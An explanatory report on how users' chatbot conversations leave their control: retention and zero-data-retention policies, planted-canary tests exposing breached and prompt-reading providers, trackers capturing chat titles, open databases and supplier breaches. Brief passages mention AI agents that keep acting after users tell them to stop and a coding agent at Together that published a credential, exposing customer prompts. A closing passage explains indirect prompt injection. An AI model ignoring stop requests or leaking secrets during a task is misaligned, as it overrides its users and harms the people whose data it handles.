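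OpenAI states that it does not sell users' data or share their ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. It could keep both promises and still use software to scan the conversations and decide which advertisements to show. The advertiser never receives the text, but if a user who has been discussing debt clicks on an advertisement for a loan, the advertiser may be able to guess something about the conversation.

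This is the same difficulty with contextual integrity that led Datta to ask for a sixth parameter. The user told OpenAI about the debt, and OpenAI is still the only company that holds the text, but it now uses the text to sell something. Christakis recommends that companies work out which laws apply before introducing such advertising, and drop the advertising if they can't protect both privacy and trust.

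### Why providers keep the text

One reason providers train on users' chats is to improve their models. OpenAI says users' content makes its models more accurate and better at solving people's problems. Microsoft argued, in the policy that King and colleagues read, that varied conversations help Copilot serve different languages and regions. King and colleagues object that such statements mention the benefits to users but leave out the risks. They also criticise the label on OpenAI's training switch, "Improve the model for everyone", for making people feel guilty about opting out. The benefits are a good reason to ask people for their chats, but they don't explain why training should be on by default.

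Abuse detection is a better argument for storing requests. Someone planning a cyberattack can divide the work among many sessions and accounts so each request looks harmless, and software that checks each request and then discards it cannot connect them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that criminals have used login credentials stolen from its business customers, which is hard to notice without a record of normal traffic. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes much the same case and also cites AI agents that carry on after a user tells them to stop.

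This argument supports keeping text for a limited period but not using it for training. Anthropic says it has never trained on business data without permission and that its storage rule is unrelated to training.

### ZDR and the strongest models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) by default for its most capable models, beginning with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It calls these "Covered Models" and keeps their prompts and answers for at least 30 days. By November the list also included Fable 5.1 and 5.2 and their Mythos counterparts. Customers with ZDR can still use older Claude models on the old terms.

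The rule also applies when customers use the models through other companies' clouds. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists sharing data with the model's provider as the only mode it allows for Fable 5. On Anthropic's own API, a customer with ZDR has to turn on 30-day retention for a workspace, a division of its account, before using a Covered Model there. Anthropic does not offer ZDR in any workspace with access to these models, so a company can keep ZDR for its legal documents by putting them in a different workspace from its Fable projects. The rule did not affect consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

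Many regulated businesses found the rule difficult to accept. On 19 August OpenAI responded to the same problem by previewing Private Safety Processing. The customer stores the text on its own systems, and OpenAI's software looks for patterns across related requests. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a suspected problem but do not see the text. In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which also lets customers keep the text, in this case in their own cloud accounts and under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the text and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate.

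Until that system is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use Fable models with ZDR. Anthropic limits this access mainly to customers' internal business applications and may withdraw it. Its classifiers still check each request as it arrives.

Anthropic refuses zero data retention (ZDR) for certain models but makes exceptions for some customers. OpenAI offers ZDR to approved customers but can withdraw it for certain models. It says it may withdraw ZDR to investigate severe risks after giving written notice. It also describes a milder measure, with the same notice, in which it keeps the text in encrypted logs that its staff may not read unless the law requires it.

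OpenAI's ordinary ZDR also has technical limits. OpenAI lists 28 API endpoints (separate functions of the API), and 15 of them are not eligible for ZDR, including the one for large batches of requests. Even on eligible endpoints, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results computed from a prompt for up to 24 hours. If a developer asks for an answer to be generated in the background, OpenAI stores it for about ten minutes so the developer can collect it.

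The two new systems weaken the claim that a provider must hold customers' text to detect abuse. However, a stored copy still exists, which an intruder or a court could seek from the customer, and both companies' software still has to read the text. The systems are also products for organisations. An individual ChatGPT user can choose a temporary chat, but OpenAI may keep a copy of it for up to 30 days.

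## Tests that plant text and watch where it turns up

Outsiders cannot inspect a provider's servers, but they can send made-up text and check whether it turns up elsewhere. Two teams did this with live services in 2026. Dragos, an American security company, hid fake passwords and private links in prompts and watched whether anyone used them. Researchers at Stony Brook University typed the same few questions into chat websites and recorded what the pages sent to other companies.

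### How a planted secret exposes its reader

HD Moore, chief research officer at Dragos, published the company's results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). From July to November, his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained canaries, unique planted strings whose later use proves that someone read or stored them. Some were web links that nobody else knew. Others were passwords, host names or AWS keys, which programs use to log in to Amazon's cloud. The keys were real but opened only empty accounts in which AWS logged every action.

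According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), Dragos could match each attempt to use a planted key to the prompt that contained it, because each key appeared in only one prompt. Suppose Dragos sends a prompt through a router to a particular model on 24 October with the zero data retention (ZDR) setting on, and records the key, time, model, router and setting. If someone tries the key a day later, the AWS log shows which key it was, and Dragos can look up the matching record. Nobody could guess such a key, and no legitimate system has a reason to try it, so a single attempt shows that the prompt reached someone who should not have had it.

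Planted links are weaker evidence of a leak than planted keys, because some chatbots open links to answer a question and some security software opens them to check for malware. A visit to a planted link proves that some system had the link, but whether it points to a leak depends on who visited, how long after the prompt, and what they did next.

A match also doesn't show which company leaked the prompt. If the text passes through a router, a reseller and the company that runs the model, any of the three could be responsible. Dragos partly addressed this by sending some keys in exactly one request to one provider. It also built what Moore calls "something like traceroute for AI inference", referring to a standard tool that lists the machines between two points on the internet. Each request contained the address of an image on Dragos' server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its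 own address and the time of the fetch. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests. A router that receives an error from the next company wraps it in its own error message, so the final reply shows the chain layer by layer.

Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred of them included a system it could not identify. This is worrying even where nobody stole anything, because customers cannot check the privacy terms of a company that specialists could not name.

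### Break-ins at three providers

Dragos found attackers stealing data from three companies that host models. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew about the thefts until Dragos told them. Dragos has not named the companies.

In the largest case, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. These requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos concludes that the attackers were copying requests as they entered the provider's system. KBY Technologies notes that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause. If it is right, no retention setting could have protected those requests, because the attackers copied them before the provider stored or discarded anything.

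In the other two cases, some of the stolen requests carried the ZDR setting. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

The attackers were looking for ways into other systems. They tested some keys within hours, listed the storage in the accounts, searched for more credentials and tried to add their own users so they could return. They also tried to switch on the AI models that AWS hosts, presumably to run them at the account holder's expense. In all, they made tens of thousands of calls to AWS with the bait keys. Secrets sent to two of the providers turned up together, almost immediately, on a single rented server, so one attacker had probably broken into both. From 1 November, that attacker also used ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing tool, to confirm that the keys still worked.

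The keys probably weren't stolen from Dragos itself. Someone who had stolen its records would have had keys from all the services it tested, but the keys in the largest case came from one provider and a few short periods.

Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports Dragos' view that the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the providers processed them alongside the planted prompts. That seems right for at least the largest case, where a thief copying all incoming requests would not have separated Dragos' prompts from other customers'. But Dragos could track only its own prompts, so its results do not show how many customers had data stolen or what that data was.

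### Sellers who read what they resold

Some prompts leaked without a break-in. In an inference marketplace, sellers offer access to AI models, and each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a seller who turns on request logging can read and keep whatever customers send.

Dragos found individuals doing this from what looked like home internet connections. They listed models at low prices, switched on logging, opened the planted links and tried the planted passwords by hand. One person in France, working from a Mac at home, copied passwords out of two prompts and typed them one at a time, trying to log in to a server as its administrator. This is the clearest evidence in the study that a human was reading prompts, since no automatic link checker does this.

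Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, adds that some of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys. A seller using stolen keys pays nothing for the model and can undercut everyone else, and the marketplace then sends that seller the traffic. A very low price is therefore a reason for suspicion, though Dragos' cases don't show what share of sellers read their customers' prompts.

Dragos found a router that was sending some of its customers' traffic to the marketplace without telling them. The router's operator told Dragos that this had stopped. Dragos has not named the marketplace or said that it is connected to OpenRouter.

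### A lab that opened private links

Moore's post also described an unnamed Chinese AI lab. Between July and October, the lab's systems fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. The rate was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or ZDR, so the privacy settings gave no visible protection. The higher rate does not necessarily mean that the lab singled those requests out, because a privacy setting changes which companies a router may use, and the marked prompts may have taken different routes.

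The same thing happened when Dragos sent prompts to American hosting companies that resell the lab's models. A host can run a model on its own machines or forward the request to the model's developer, and the customer can't easily tell which from the answer. So someone who chose an American host to keep text out of China may have sent it there anyway.

Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one of its prompts, someone posted the secret link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters, so the person who posted it must have found the rest in a stored copy. The people in the chat may have been staff investigating Dragos' complaint, but even then, they could find the link only because a system had kept it for more than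 three weeks.

On 26 November Reuters reported that Dragos had identified the lab as MiniMax, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026). The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) gives further details from the Reuters report:

- Visitors repeatedly opened the links two to three days after Dragos sent the prompts.
- Dragos noticed unusual traffic from the Moscow region connected with the links, but could not confirm that anyone had opened them there.
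- The link-opening stopped on 22 October. After that, someone tried to download private collections of software code that the prompts had mentioned.

The delay before a planted link is visited matters more than the visit. A system that opens the link within seconds may need it to answer the question and can then discard it. If the visit comes two days later, the system has kept at least the link, which is hard to reconcile with zero retention. A Korean report, *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026), puts the delay at 40 to 130 hours.

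Large American providers also came back to fetch planted links. Cornelißen mentions one provider that did so more than two months after a single request to its search service. These visits are weaker evidence of a broken promise, because a search service has ordinary reasons to store addresses and revisit them.

### How the companies replied

In an explanation published on 24 November, MiniMax said that its security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some requests forwarded by other companies, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. Some of these requests were marked ZDR. MiniMax says it has since disabled the mechanism on the forwarding paths it has confirmed and deleted the stored addresses. It also says that it recorded only web and IP addresses, and that it found no sign, in the requests it checked, of prompts or answers reaching third parties.

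An automatic scanner would fit much of what Dragos saw, since it could open a large share of links, ignore privacy settings and return after a delay. Dragos inferred from the link in the Feishu chat that someone had a stored copy of the full prompt, but the link may have come from a simpler source, a log of web addresses, which would also have contained it in full.

The explanation is less convincing for the attempts to download private code, which began after the scanning had stopped. The News International reports that MiniMax did not comment on those attempts or on the Feishu chat. The logs held only addresses, but anyone with the link to a shared document can often open it, so the address may be the most sensitive part of the prompt.

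OpenRouter, the best-known router, gives customers access to more than 600 models from more than 80 providers. It had already emailed users to warn that third parties might have read prompts sent to MiniMax models. OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published on 22 November, that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each being one provider's entry point for one model. Researchers had flagged some of the providers concerned, and OpenRouter cut further endpoints as a precaution. It also notified customers who might be affected. It says the tests showed no breach of its own systems.

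OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos' method to run such tests continually, and is checking network paths for providers that forward requests to others. An endpoint has to pass validation before it regains zero data retention (ZDR) status. Previously, OpenRouter listed endpoints as eligible without this kind of test, so customers who set the ZDR option were relying largely on what providers told OpenRouter.

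Four other companies published notices. Cornelißen summarises those from Together, Phala and Novita, which host models for other businesses.

| Company | What it reported | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together | An intruder downloaded stored samples of customers' prompts and searched them for credentials | MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, mainly on 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that was running without its full protections, and could read requests while the server processed them | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
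| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to MiniMax's own API, where third parties may have read or stored them | MiniMax models, no dates given |
| Atlas Cloud | It stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told users to treat any secret they had sent as exposed | MiniMax M3, M2.7 and M3.1 Flash |

According to Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, Together had collected samples of customer prompts for software testing, with authorisation, and stored them in a private online repository. An AI agent working on one of Together's public software projects then included a credential for that repository in the code it published. An intruder took data that included five decoy credentials security researchers had planted. Together has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

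Atlas Cloud gives customers the most useful advice, which is to search both their prompts and the model's answers for keys, passwords and private links, and to revoke any they find. The answers matter because a model that edits a file containing a password will often repeat the password in its reply.

Dragos has not said whether any of these companies is among the three in which it found attackers. Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has said whether those three are the ones OpenRouter removed.

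### Whether providers honour zero data retention

The results show that text can escape in several ways despite a ZDR setting, and most of these would remain even if every provider kept its promise not to store text. An attacker inside the provider's systems can copy a request before it would be stored, and a reseller can keep the text it forwards.

According to Dragos, a privacy setting binds only the company that receives the request first, while every later company in the chain sees the entire prompt and answer. A customer who sends text straight to OpenAI under ZDR has a contract with the company that runs the model, but one who uses a router depends on the router's arrangements with the host, and perhaps on the host's arrangements with the lab, without being able to read either. This makes it hard to say who broke a promise when a lab stores links from a ZDR request that an American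 reseller forwarded to it.

Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, calls the ZDR setting "sort of a wish, not a hard rule", and argues that there was no security breach, only providers going back on their word. The first point is fair for routers. The second fits the marketplace sellers and the Chinese lab well enough, but not the three break-ins, where the providers were also victims. Choosing honest providers protects customers from the sellers but not from intruders.

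OpenRouter's customers can reduce the number of companies that might see their text, but the settings are easy to confuse. Turning off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on prompts but not those that store them. A separate data collection setting, which is permissive by default, can exclude providers that store prompts, and another setting restricts requests to ZDR endpoints. Dragos recommends choosing providers by hand, checking that the privacy settings change where requests go, and avoiding reseller marketplaces. It considers buying directly from a major provider the option that exposes text the least, apart from running a model on one's own machines. A few services use special hardware to prevent the operator from reading the text.

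Dragos also suggests that developers plant canaries in their own prompts and treat any use of one as an incident. This takes little effort and would have alerted the three providers' customers months earlier. With canaries, senders know when to start changing passwords, though the prompt itself is still unprotected.

### What canaries miss

A canary triggers an alert only when someone acts on it. If an attacker copies prompts to sell the business plans in them, or a provider quietly uses ZDR requests to train a model, nobody tries the keys and Dragos sees nothing. A careful attacker might also recognise the canary, since an empty AWS account looks odd. Dragos' count of three breached providers is therefore a minimum, and the absence of an alert doesn't prove that a provider keeps its promises.

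The figures are also a poor measure of ordinary risk. Every one of Dragos' two million prompts contained something that a thief would want to try, so they were not a sample of what people send. A hospital letter with no password in it may pass through the same compromised server and attract no interest, though the thief would still have a copy.

Dragos sells security services, so it benefits when companies worry about their suppliers, and outsiders cannot check its claims about providers it has not named. The companies' responses are the best reason to believe the main findings. MiniMax acknowledged opening links from ZDR requests, Together confirmed that its stolen samples contained planted credentials, and OpenRouter removed three of its own suppliers, which it had no commercial reason to do if it thought the research was wrong. The only such confirmation for the reports of marketplace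 sellers is the router operator's statement that it had stopped forwarding traffic.

### How a chat's title reaches advertising companies

Prompts can also leak through the web page where the user types them, before they reach any provider. Many chat websites carry other companies' trackers. Encryption between the browser and the site doesn't prevent these leaks, because the trackers run inside the page, where the text is already readable. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027; released October 2026) looked for such leaks on 42 chat websites.

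A web page's title appears on its browser tab. On a news site the title is usually the headline, and a tracker reads it along with the page's address to learn what interests the visitor. On a chat website the title can be more personal. After the user's first message, the site generates a short title that summarises the conversation, and often makes it the page title or lists it in the sidebar. The next time the user does something the tracker is watching for, the tracker reads the page title and sends it to its owner's server.

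If the patient from the first section pastes her hospital letter into such a site, the title might name her illness. The tracker's owner would then learn her diagnosis, even though no one designed the system to collect diagnoses. Bekos and colleagues describe this kind of capture as inadvertent, because the scripts work the same way on a chat site as they do everywhere else. A script can also read the prompt, since it is part of the page.

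The tracker may also be able to identify her. Many trackers monitor the forms on a page and can copy the email address when someone signs up for an account. The tracker then stores an identifier in the browser and can connect the address with the titles it receives later. In contextual integrity terms, this adds a recipient that the user has never heard of and that can identify whom the information is about.

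### What the audit found

Bekos and colleagues chose 25 general-purpose chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, from a public popularity ranking. They added 17 specialised sites for health, law and education. All 42 offered free access through a web browser.

On each general-purpose site, the researchers created an account and asked about the weather in a city. They then opened a new chat, asked for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood, and switched between the two conversations. They started each session with a clean browser and the site's default settings, and accepted cookies when asked. Where the site allowed it, they repeated the session with a different type of email address. On the specialised sites, they asked one general question and one sensitive one. For example, they described symptoms of anxiety and asked about medication on the health sites, and asked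 about immigration status on the legal sites.

The researchers recorded everything the browser sent out and searched it for the prompts and the generated titles. They counted a leak only if the text went to a separate company, so traffic from Claude's website to Anthropic did not count. They also left out companies that just deliver web pages or process payments. The count is conservative because it covers only analytics and advertising companies.

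| Finding | Number of sites |
|---|---|
| Sent conversation titles to trackers | 21 of 42 |
| Sent users' prompts word for word to trackers | 9 of 42 |
| General-purpose sites that sent titles or prompts | 13 of 25 |
| Of those 13, sites that also sent the user's email address to trackers | 11 |

At least eight of the 21 sites that leaked titles were specialised, since at most 13 were general-purpose. The health, law and education sites were therefore about as likely as the others to pass on titles, although their users have more reason to expect privacy. A title such as "Anxiety medication options" on a site for emotional support may be as revealing as the conversation it summarises.

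A second round of tests identified the cause of each leak. The researchers used a modified Chromium browser that logs each action a script takes, and ran five kinds of interaction separately to see which one triggered the tracker. They found that the scripts were reading titles through the same functions they use to describe pages on ordinary websites.

The researchers also counted the outside domains that each site's security settings allow its pages to contact. You.com listed 66, QuillBot 57 and Claude 56. A site may permit a company's script that never reads a conversation, so a long list is not evidence of a leak.

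### A smaller audit and the limits of both

Jazlan and colleagues had earlier audited 20 general-purpose chatbots, in what Bekos and colleagues call the first measurement of tracking on chat websites. They sent each chatbot one prompt, recorded the network traffic, and found that some of the sites shared information about the conversation with at least one outside company. Another team had analysed recorded traffic from four prominent chatbots.

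A test with one prompt will miss many title leaks because the site creates the title only after the first message, and the tracker may not read it until the user sends another message or opens a different chat. Bekos and colleagues found more partly because they used the sites for longer, as real users do, and partly because they included specialised services. The two audits therefore cannot show whether tracking on chat websites has increased.

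Both audits recorded what left the browser, so unlike Dragos, they did not depend on a thief using a password. But a chat company can send data to an advertising firm from its own servers, which no test in the user's browser would detect. The audits also do not show what the trackers' owners did with the titles, or whether anyone there looked at them. Users have nevertheless brought class actions against OpenAI and Perplexity over trackers on the companies' sites.

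Bekos and colleagues ran one session per configuration, from the eastern United States, between 6 and 20 May 2026. Some sites have changed since, so the figures apply only to that period. Trackers may also behave differently for people who refuse cookies or for visitors in Europe, where the law requires consent for most trackers. The researchers did not test mobile apps, which many people use instead of the websites and may contain other trackers.

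The title leaks would be fairly easy to fix. A site could give every conversation page the same neutral title, or keep outside scripts off the pages where people type. Users can install a tracker blocker in the meantime, but it won't stop data the company sends from its own servers.

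## Reported breaches and accidental publication

Most of what the public knows about leaked conversations comes from case reports, which a company or a journalist publishes after somebody notices that strangers can read private chats. These reports often name the company and the cause, but they don't give a rate. Calculating one would require counting the services where nothing went wrong and the breaches that nobody noticed. Unnoticed breaches do exist, since the three companies where Dragos found intruders didn't know about the intrusions until Dragos contacted them.

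### Two faults in ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own sidebars. They posted screenshots on Reddit, and OpenAI took the service offline for nearly ten hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says a bug leaked sensitive ChatGPT user data*.

OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source library that connects its servers to Redis, which temporarily stores user information for fast access. If a request was interrupted at the wrong moment, its response could remain in the connection and go to the next user of that connection. This usually caused an error, but if the data had the format the software expected, ChatGPT displayed it as that user's own. The fault had been rare until that morning, when OpenAI changed its server in a way that interrupted many more requests.

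A few users may also have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. The bug may have revealed payment details, such as names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI sent a patch to the library's maintainers, notified the affected users and apologised. No misuse is publicly known, and the bug would have been of little use to a thief, who could not choose whose data appeared.

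The flaw that OpenAI repaired in October 2026 was more dangerous because an attacker could choose the victim. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how researchers at the company Parameter found it. ChatGPT can display small web pages inside a conversation, and it runs them in an isolated frame because their code may be hostile. A mathematics library on the main page accepted messages from that frame without checking who had sent them. This let the researchers get their code into the main page, where the browser treated it as part of ChatGPT.

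The attacker then only had to use ChatGPT's ordinary sharing feature to publish a conversation and send someone the link. When a signed-in user opened it, the code could act as that user. In the researchers' tests, it listed the user's conversations, fetched one the user had never shared, and sent data from it to an outside server.

Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October, and OpenAI confirmed it on 21 October and fixed it on 26 October, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). The researchers had tested it only on their own accounts. It is unclear how long the flaw had existed, and no attacks using it are publicly known. OpenAI paid a $5,000 reward, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, calls a bit cheap for something this serious. His criticism is reasonable, since a criminal seeking a particular lawyer's chats might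 have paid far more.

A third report, *URGENT*, is harder to judge. This write-up on the bug-reporting platform Bugcrowd describes how the security researcher Adam Uzonyi received detailed information from ChatGPT that had not come from his own account or uploads. The report received the highest severity rating and a $2,000 reward. It suggests that data may have crossed between customers on shared servers or in a search system, but nobody has established the cause. Chatbots also invent convincing personal details, so an unfamiliar name in an answer is weak evidence of a leak unless someone can match it to a real person's data.

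### Storage left open

The largest exposures reported in the news come from databases and file stores left open to the internet. In January 2025, the cloud security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that needed no password. Its researchers found it "within minutes" of starting to look, Fortune (2025) reported, and could have taken full control of it. Wiz's chief technology officer told Reuters that DeepSeek closed it in under an hour, but that it was so easy to find that others probably had too.

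The DeepSeek logs began on 6 January, according to BeyondMachines' *Researchers discover DeepSeek servers exposed unprotected leaking sensitive records*, and Wiz published its findings on 29 January, so the data covered about three weeks. The database may have been open for less time, or for longer if DeepSeek had deleted older entries.

302.ai is a router that gives its customers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported finding 17.6 million of 302.ai's files in a publicly accessible store. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) describes the files as mostly images, video and audio, with more than 144,000 chat logs among them. Some of the logs contained home addresses and dates of birth. Others came from a sex-doll maker's customer-support chatbot, and the company's customers had probably never heard of 302.ai.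 The exposure did not involve the model providers' own systems.

| Service | Date | What was open | How long | Finder | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WotNot, a chatbot builder | 2024 | 346,381 files, including passports and medical records | Over two months after the first warning | Cybernews | Closed it eventually |
| DeepSeek | January 2025 | Over a million log entries, including chat histories and API secrets | Unknown | Wiz | Closed it within an hour |
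| Vyro AI, maker of Chatly and Chatbotx | September 2025 | 116 GB of live logs, including login tokens | Unknown | Cybernews | — |
| Chat & Ask AI | January 2026 | 300 million messages from over 25 million users | Unknown | A researcher called Harry | Fixed it within hours |
| Bondu, an AI toy | January 2026 | Over 50,000 children's chat logs | Unknown | Security researchers | Closed it |
| 302.ai | October 2026 | 17.6 million files, including 144,000 chat logs | Unknown | Cybernews | Took it offline when contacted |

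Nobody has publicly shown that a criminal copied any of this data, but that is reassuring only if the companies recorded who accessed it. Cybernews found no evidence that anyone malicious had opened the 302.ai files. At Chat & Ask AI, the only person known to have taken messages is Harry, who reported the problem. 404 Media reports that he extracted a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users to analyse. The headline figure of 300 million is the number he could have read.

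Cybernews found three of the six. Outsiders with the right software can scan the internet for open storage without the owner's permission, but they can't scan for an employee who reads customers' chats out of curiosity. Open databases are therefore over-represented in the public record, though nobody can tell by how much.

### Large providers and the apps built on their models

Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) describes Chat & Ask AI, which had more than 50 million users, as a "wrapper", an app that passes messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The app's maker, Codeway, stored the conversations in Google's Firebase, a set of tools for mobile apps, but misconfigured the access rules. As a result, almost anyone could register as an authorised user and read complete chat histories, including requests for help with suicide.

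Harry built a tool to test other iPhone apps for the same mistake and found it in 103 of 200, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. If he picked apps he already suspected, that rate is far too high for apps in general.

*Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) gives one of the few leak counts that come with the total number checked. Researchers examined 159,041 apps built with Lovable, a service that writes software from a user's description, and found that about 4,000 (roughly 2.5%) leaked private data. Many of these apps are not chatbots, and some probably have hardly any users, so the figure isn't the probability that a given conversation leaks. It does suggest that people are publishing many apps without checking who can read the data.

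*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN, a company that sells privacy software, searched for AI systems that anyone on the internet could reach and found 36,769, of which only 2% required a login. This result is weaker evidence than it appears because the search started from systems that were already exposed, and some of those will be experiments that hold nobody's data.

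The small companies tend to make basic mistakes. Anyone with a Gmail account could open Bondu's portal and read what children had told their toys, according to the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* (2025) reports that Vyro AI's three apps sent their logs to an unprotected server. The server held only a few days of logs at a time, but Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server* adds that search engines had indexed it and that the login tokens in it could have given strangers access to users' accounts. TechRadar's *AI chatbot builder leaks hundreds of thousands of records online* describes WotNot's delay in responding to warnings, which a large provider would normally have staff to read.

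OpenAI's two faults were subtler. One appeared only when requests broke off at a particular moment, and the other came from several features interacting in a way their designers had not foreseen. OpenAI also pays people to report problems. So the evidence favours the large providers, with DeepSeek as the obvious exception. Researchers probably also examine ChatGPT far more closely than any small app, so the public record understates the difference. But one large provider may hold the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, and a single serious intrusion there could do more harm than all the small leaks together.

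### Chats that users published by accident

In 2025, sharing features in three chatbots made private conversations public. The features worked as designed, but many users misunderstood them.

ChatGPT's screen for creating a shared link once had a checkbox that made the chat "discoverable", with a note in smaller type that it could then appear in web searches. In July 2025 Fast Company found about 4,500 such conversations through Google, including some about addiction and abuse. OpenAI withdrew the option within days and worked with search engines to remove the results. Copies remained in web archives, where Mollaeefar and colleagues found some of the shared chats they studied.

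In August 2025, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Pressing the share button created a public page, with no on-screen notice that Google might list it. Forbes found medical questions and at least one password in the conversations.

Meta's AI app launched in April 2025 with a public feed called Discover. In June, journalists found people posting questions there about their illnesses and legal troubles, sometimes under accounts that showed their real names. As Meta pointed out, chats stayed private unless users pressed "Share" and then "Post". The company then added a warning that posts were public.

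Some of these cases are more clearly leaks than others. Meta's users had to tap twice to publish a chat, which is reasonable evidence that some of them knew what they were doing, whereas someone who sent a Grok link to one colleague had no reason to expect it to reach a search engine. Nissenbaum's framework helps explain the difference, because the Grok user agreed to one recipient and the software made the chat public. The totals don't measure harm, since many people share chats because they are funny or useful.

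ChatGPT users can still review and delete their shared links in the settings. InternetUA reports that the researchers advise opening shared chats from unknown sources in a private browser tab, without logging in. An attacker exploiting a flaw like the one Parameter found would then have no signed-in session to steal from.

### Breaches at suppliers

An AI company's customer data can be stolen from its vendors. In November 2025 an attacker exported data from Mixpanel, an analytics firm that OpenAI used on its website for API customers. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, which could help someone write a fake email from OpenAI, but no prompts, answers or passwords. OpenAI received a copy of the stolen data on 25 November, more than two weeks after the theft, and told its customers the next day. It also stopped using Mixpanel.

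In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, reaching salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no conversations, source code or model weights, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its rules for reporting bugs, and Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. Another group using the same route might not have disclosed the intrusion.

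In both of these cases the supplier did not hold the conversations. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, was also breached, and it did receive conversations. Notion, which makes software that companies use for notes and documents, sent Fireworks transcripts of its customers' AI chats, and a model there sorted them by topic. Notion used the results for Insights, a feature that shows managers how their staff use AI.

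Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two attacks. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October. In the second, criminals broke into a cloud company on 23 October and a day later reached the Fireworks development machines it hosted. Fireworks told Notion on 2 November that the thieves had accessed a small set of data. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), this set contained only invented test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks on 4 November. It learned on 6 November that the thieves might also have taken customers' data, and it began contacting the affected customers on 9 November, about two weeks after the thieves obtained the transcripts.

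Notion says that under 1% of workspaces were affected and that most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, objects that this helps little if the chat itself contains a customer's name or a draft contract. He also cites Notion's help page, where the company admits that Fireworks had promised by contract to keep no data, but that the investigation found Fireworks had kept some. In its own update, Fireworks says its inference service stores nothing by default and was unaffected. The update doesn't mention Notion, so it remains unexplained why the transcripts were stored.

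Notion's ZDR promise to its largest customers would not have covered this breach. As Cornelißen points out, the promise applies to requests that Notion sends to model providers, not to features like Insights, for which Notion has to store the chats. Notion notified the owners of affected workspaces. Users on the forum Hacker News said that ordinary members heard nothing unless the owner told them, so the person who typed a password into a chat might not have known to change it. A week later, Notion also reported that the breach had exposed customers' API keys for other services (Gonzales, 2026, *Notion Breach Fallout*).

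In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) list nine companies that disclosed intrusions that month, including Fireworks. They find that the attackers were mainly hunting for stored keys that give access to AI models, which criminals resell, so they may not have wanted the conversations. In one case they followed, the thieves tested a stolen key within 30 minutes of taking it. Days later, they used it to make about 800,000 requests in 30 hours at the owner's expense.

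### Hidden instructions and connected assistants

Many assistants can now read a user's mailbox, calendar or files, and an attacker can exploit this access without breaking into any system. A language model receives the user's request and the documents it should work on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from other text. An attacker can therefore put instructions in a document the assistant will read, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

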